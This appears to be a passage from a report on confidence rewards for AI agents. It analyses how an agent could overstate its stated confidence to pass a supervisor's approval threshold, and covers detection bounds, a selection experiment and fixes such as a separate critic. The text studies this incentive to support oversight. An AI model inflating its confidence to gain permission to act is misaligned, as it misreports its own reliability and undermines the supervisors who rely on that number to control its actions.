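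The agents could also have become more predictable by always succeeding or always failing at a given task. Before training, 20 of the test tasks had both successful and failed attempts. After training, the number was between 15 and 20 for the four versions of the confidence reward and 15 for the control that rewarded only the format. The confidence reward therefore doesn't seem to have made the outcomes more uniform, though a small effect could go undetected with so few tasks.

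### When confidence earns permission

Hathidara's agents gained nothing from sounding confident. But in practice, a supervisor might let an agent act alone only if its stated confidence is high enough. If training then rewards the agent for what it achieves by acting, the agent can earn more reward by overstating its confidence to get permission.

An agent whose chance of success p is below the threshold t can get permission by stating t, which costs (t − p)² in expected score. The table gives this cost for a threshold of 80%. Overstating pays if the benefit B of permission satisfies

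B > (t − p)²

| Chance of success | Cost of stating 80% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0025 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.36 |

If B is 0.05, the agent should state exactly 80% for every task where its chance of success is between about 58% and 80%. The supervisor then can't use the stated number to tell these tasks apart.

One response is to raise the threshold. Lovén and colleagues show that a supervisor who wants to approve only tasks with a chance of success of at least m should require a stated confidence of m + √B. If m is 80% and B is 0.01, the threshold should be 90%. Agents with a chance between 80% and 90% will then state 90%, and those below 80% won't, because the penalty for exaggerating that much would exceed the benefit of approval. The supervisor approves the right tasks, although a stated 90% can now mean any chance from 80% to 90%. This works only if B is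 known, is the same for every task and is no larger than (1 − m)², which is 0.04 here. If B is 0.05, the supervisor will approve agents with a chance of 78% even at a threshold of 100%.

Lovén and colleagues call their main theorem a trilemma. An agent can't always choose the most valuable action, state its confidence honestly and get permission if that action's chance of success is sometimes below the threshold. If the agent chooses such an action and honestly states its chance of success, the supervisor refuses permission. The agent can avoid refusal only by exaggerating its confidence or choosing a safer, less valuable action. The theorem adds little to the definition of the threshold, which already implies that some actions will be blocked. The inequality for B is more informative because it shows when an agent gains by getting round the threshold.

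The theorem requires honest confidence for every individual task, which is stricter than calibration. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 99% chance of success and half have a 71% chance. If the agent states 85% every time, it is perfectly calibrated on average and always gets permission, but the supervisor can't tell from its confidence which tasks are riskier. The Brier score would reveal this problem, which ECE would miss, because the missing resolution adds about 0.02 to the expected penalty.

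Exaggeration also takes time to detect. According to a bound in the paper, about 600 actions are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points with a 5% chance of either kind of error, and about 15,000 are enough for an exaggeration of two points.

An agent might not learn the best exaggeration through training. With a sharp approval threshold at 80%, raising the stated confidence from an honest 70% to 75% slightly lowers the expected Brier reward without making approval more likely, so an honest agent that only makes small changes can stay honest. Training can reinforce stating 80% only if the agent sometimes does so. If approval instead becomes gradually more likely as the stated confidence rises, even a small exaggeration can raise the expected total reward.

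Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive without training a model. They generated up to 32 responses to each of 100 tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the average probability of each response's tokens as its confidence. Using the correctness of each response, they then selected one per task by its Brier reward, with or without a bonus for passing a confidence threshold. Without the bonus, choosing among 32 responses halved the Brier score. With a large bonus, the score was 41% worse than without one. When the threshold was 70% and the model's accuracy was below it, the selected response's confidence was between 70% and 80% in 66% of cases, compared with 19% without selection.

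Two other models showed the same pattern. But the selection program applied the formula directly, so the experiment mostly confirms what scores well under the formula. It doesn't show that a language model would learn to exaggerate during reinforcement learning.

The paper proposes two solutions, both of which accept that the agent can't always act alone. In the first, the agent passes every task below the threshold to a person or a more capable system to carry out. This preserves the value of the task if the substitute is good enough. But the agent could still gain by exaggerating, so something else has to enforce the rule.

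The second way is to have a separate critic state the confidence and to reward it only for accuracy. The critic's reward does not depend on whether permission is granted, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. However, it needs as much knowledge of the task as the agent has. Damani and colleagues' experiments are somewhat encouraging, because their separate classifiers ranked mathematics answers better than the RLCR model's own confidence did.

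Small errors by the critic matter more for safety than for its Brier score. Suppose the tasks' chances of success are evenly spread from 0% to 100% and the critic is typically off by two percentage points. Its expected Brier score is then only 0.0004 worse than a perfect critic's, but about 0.8% of all tasks get permission when they should not.
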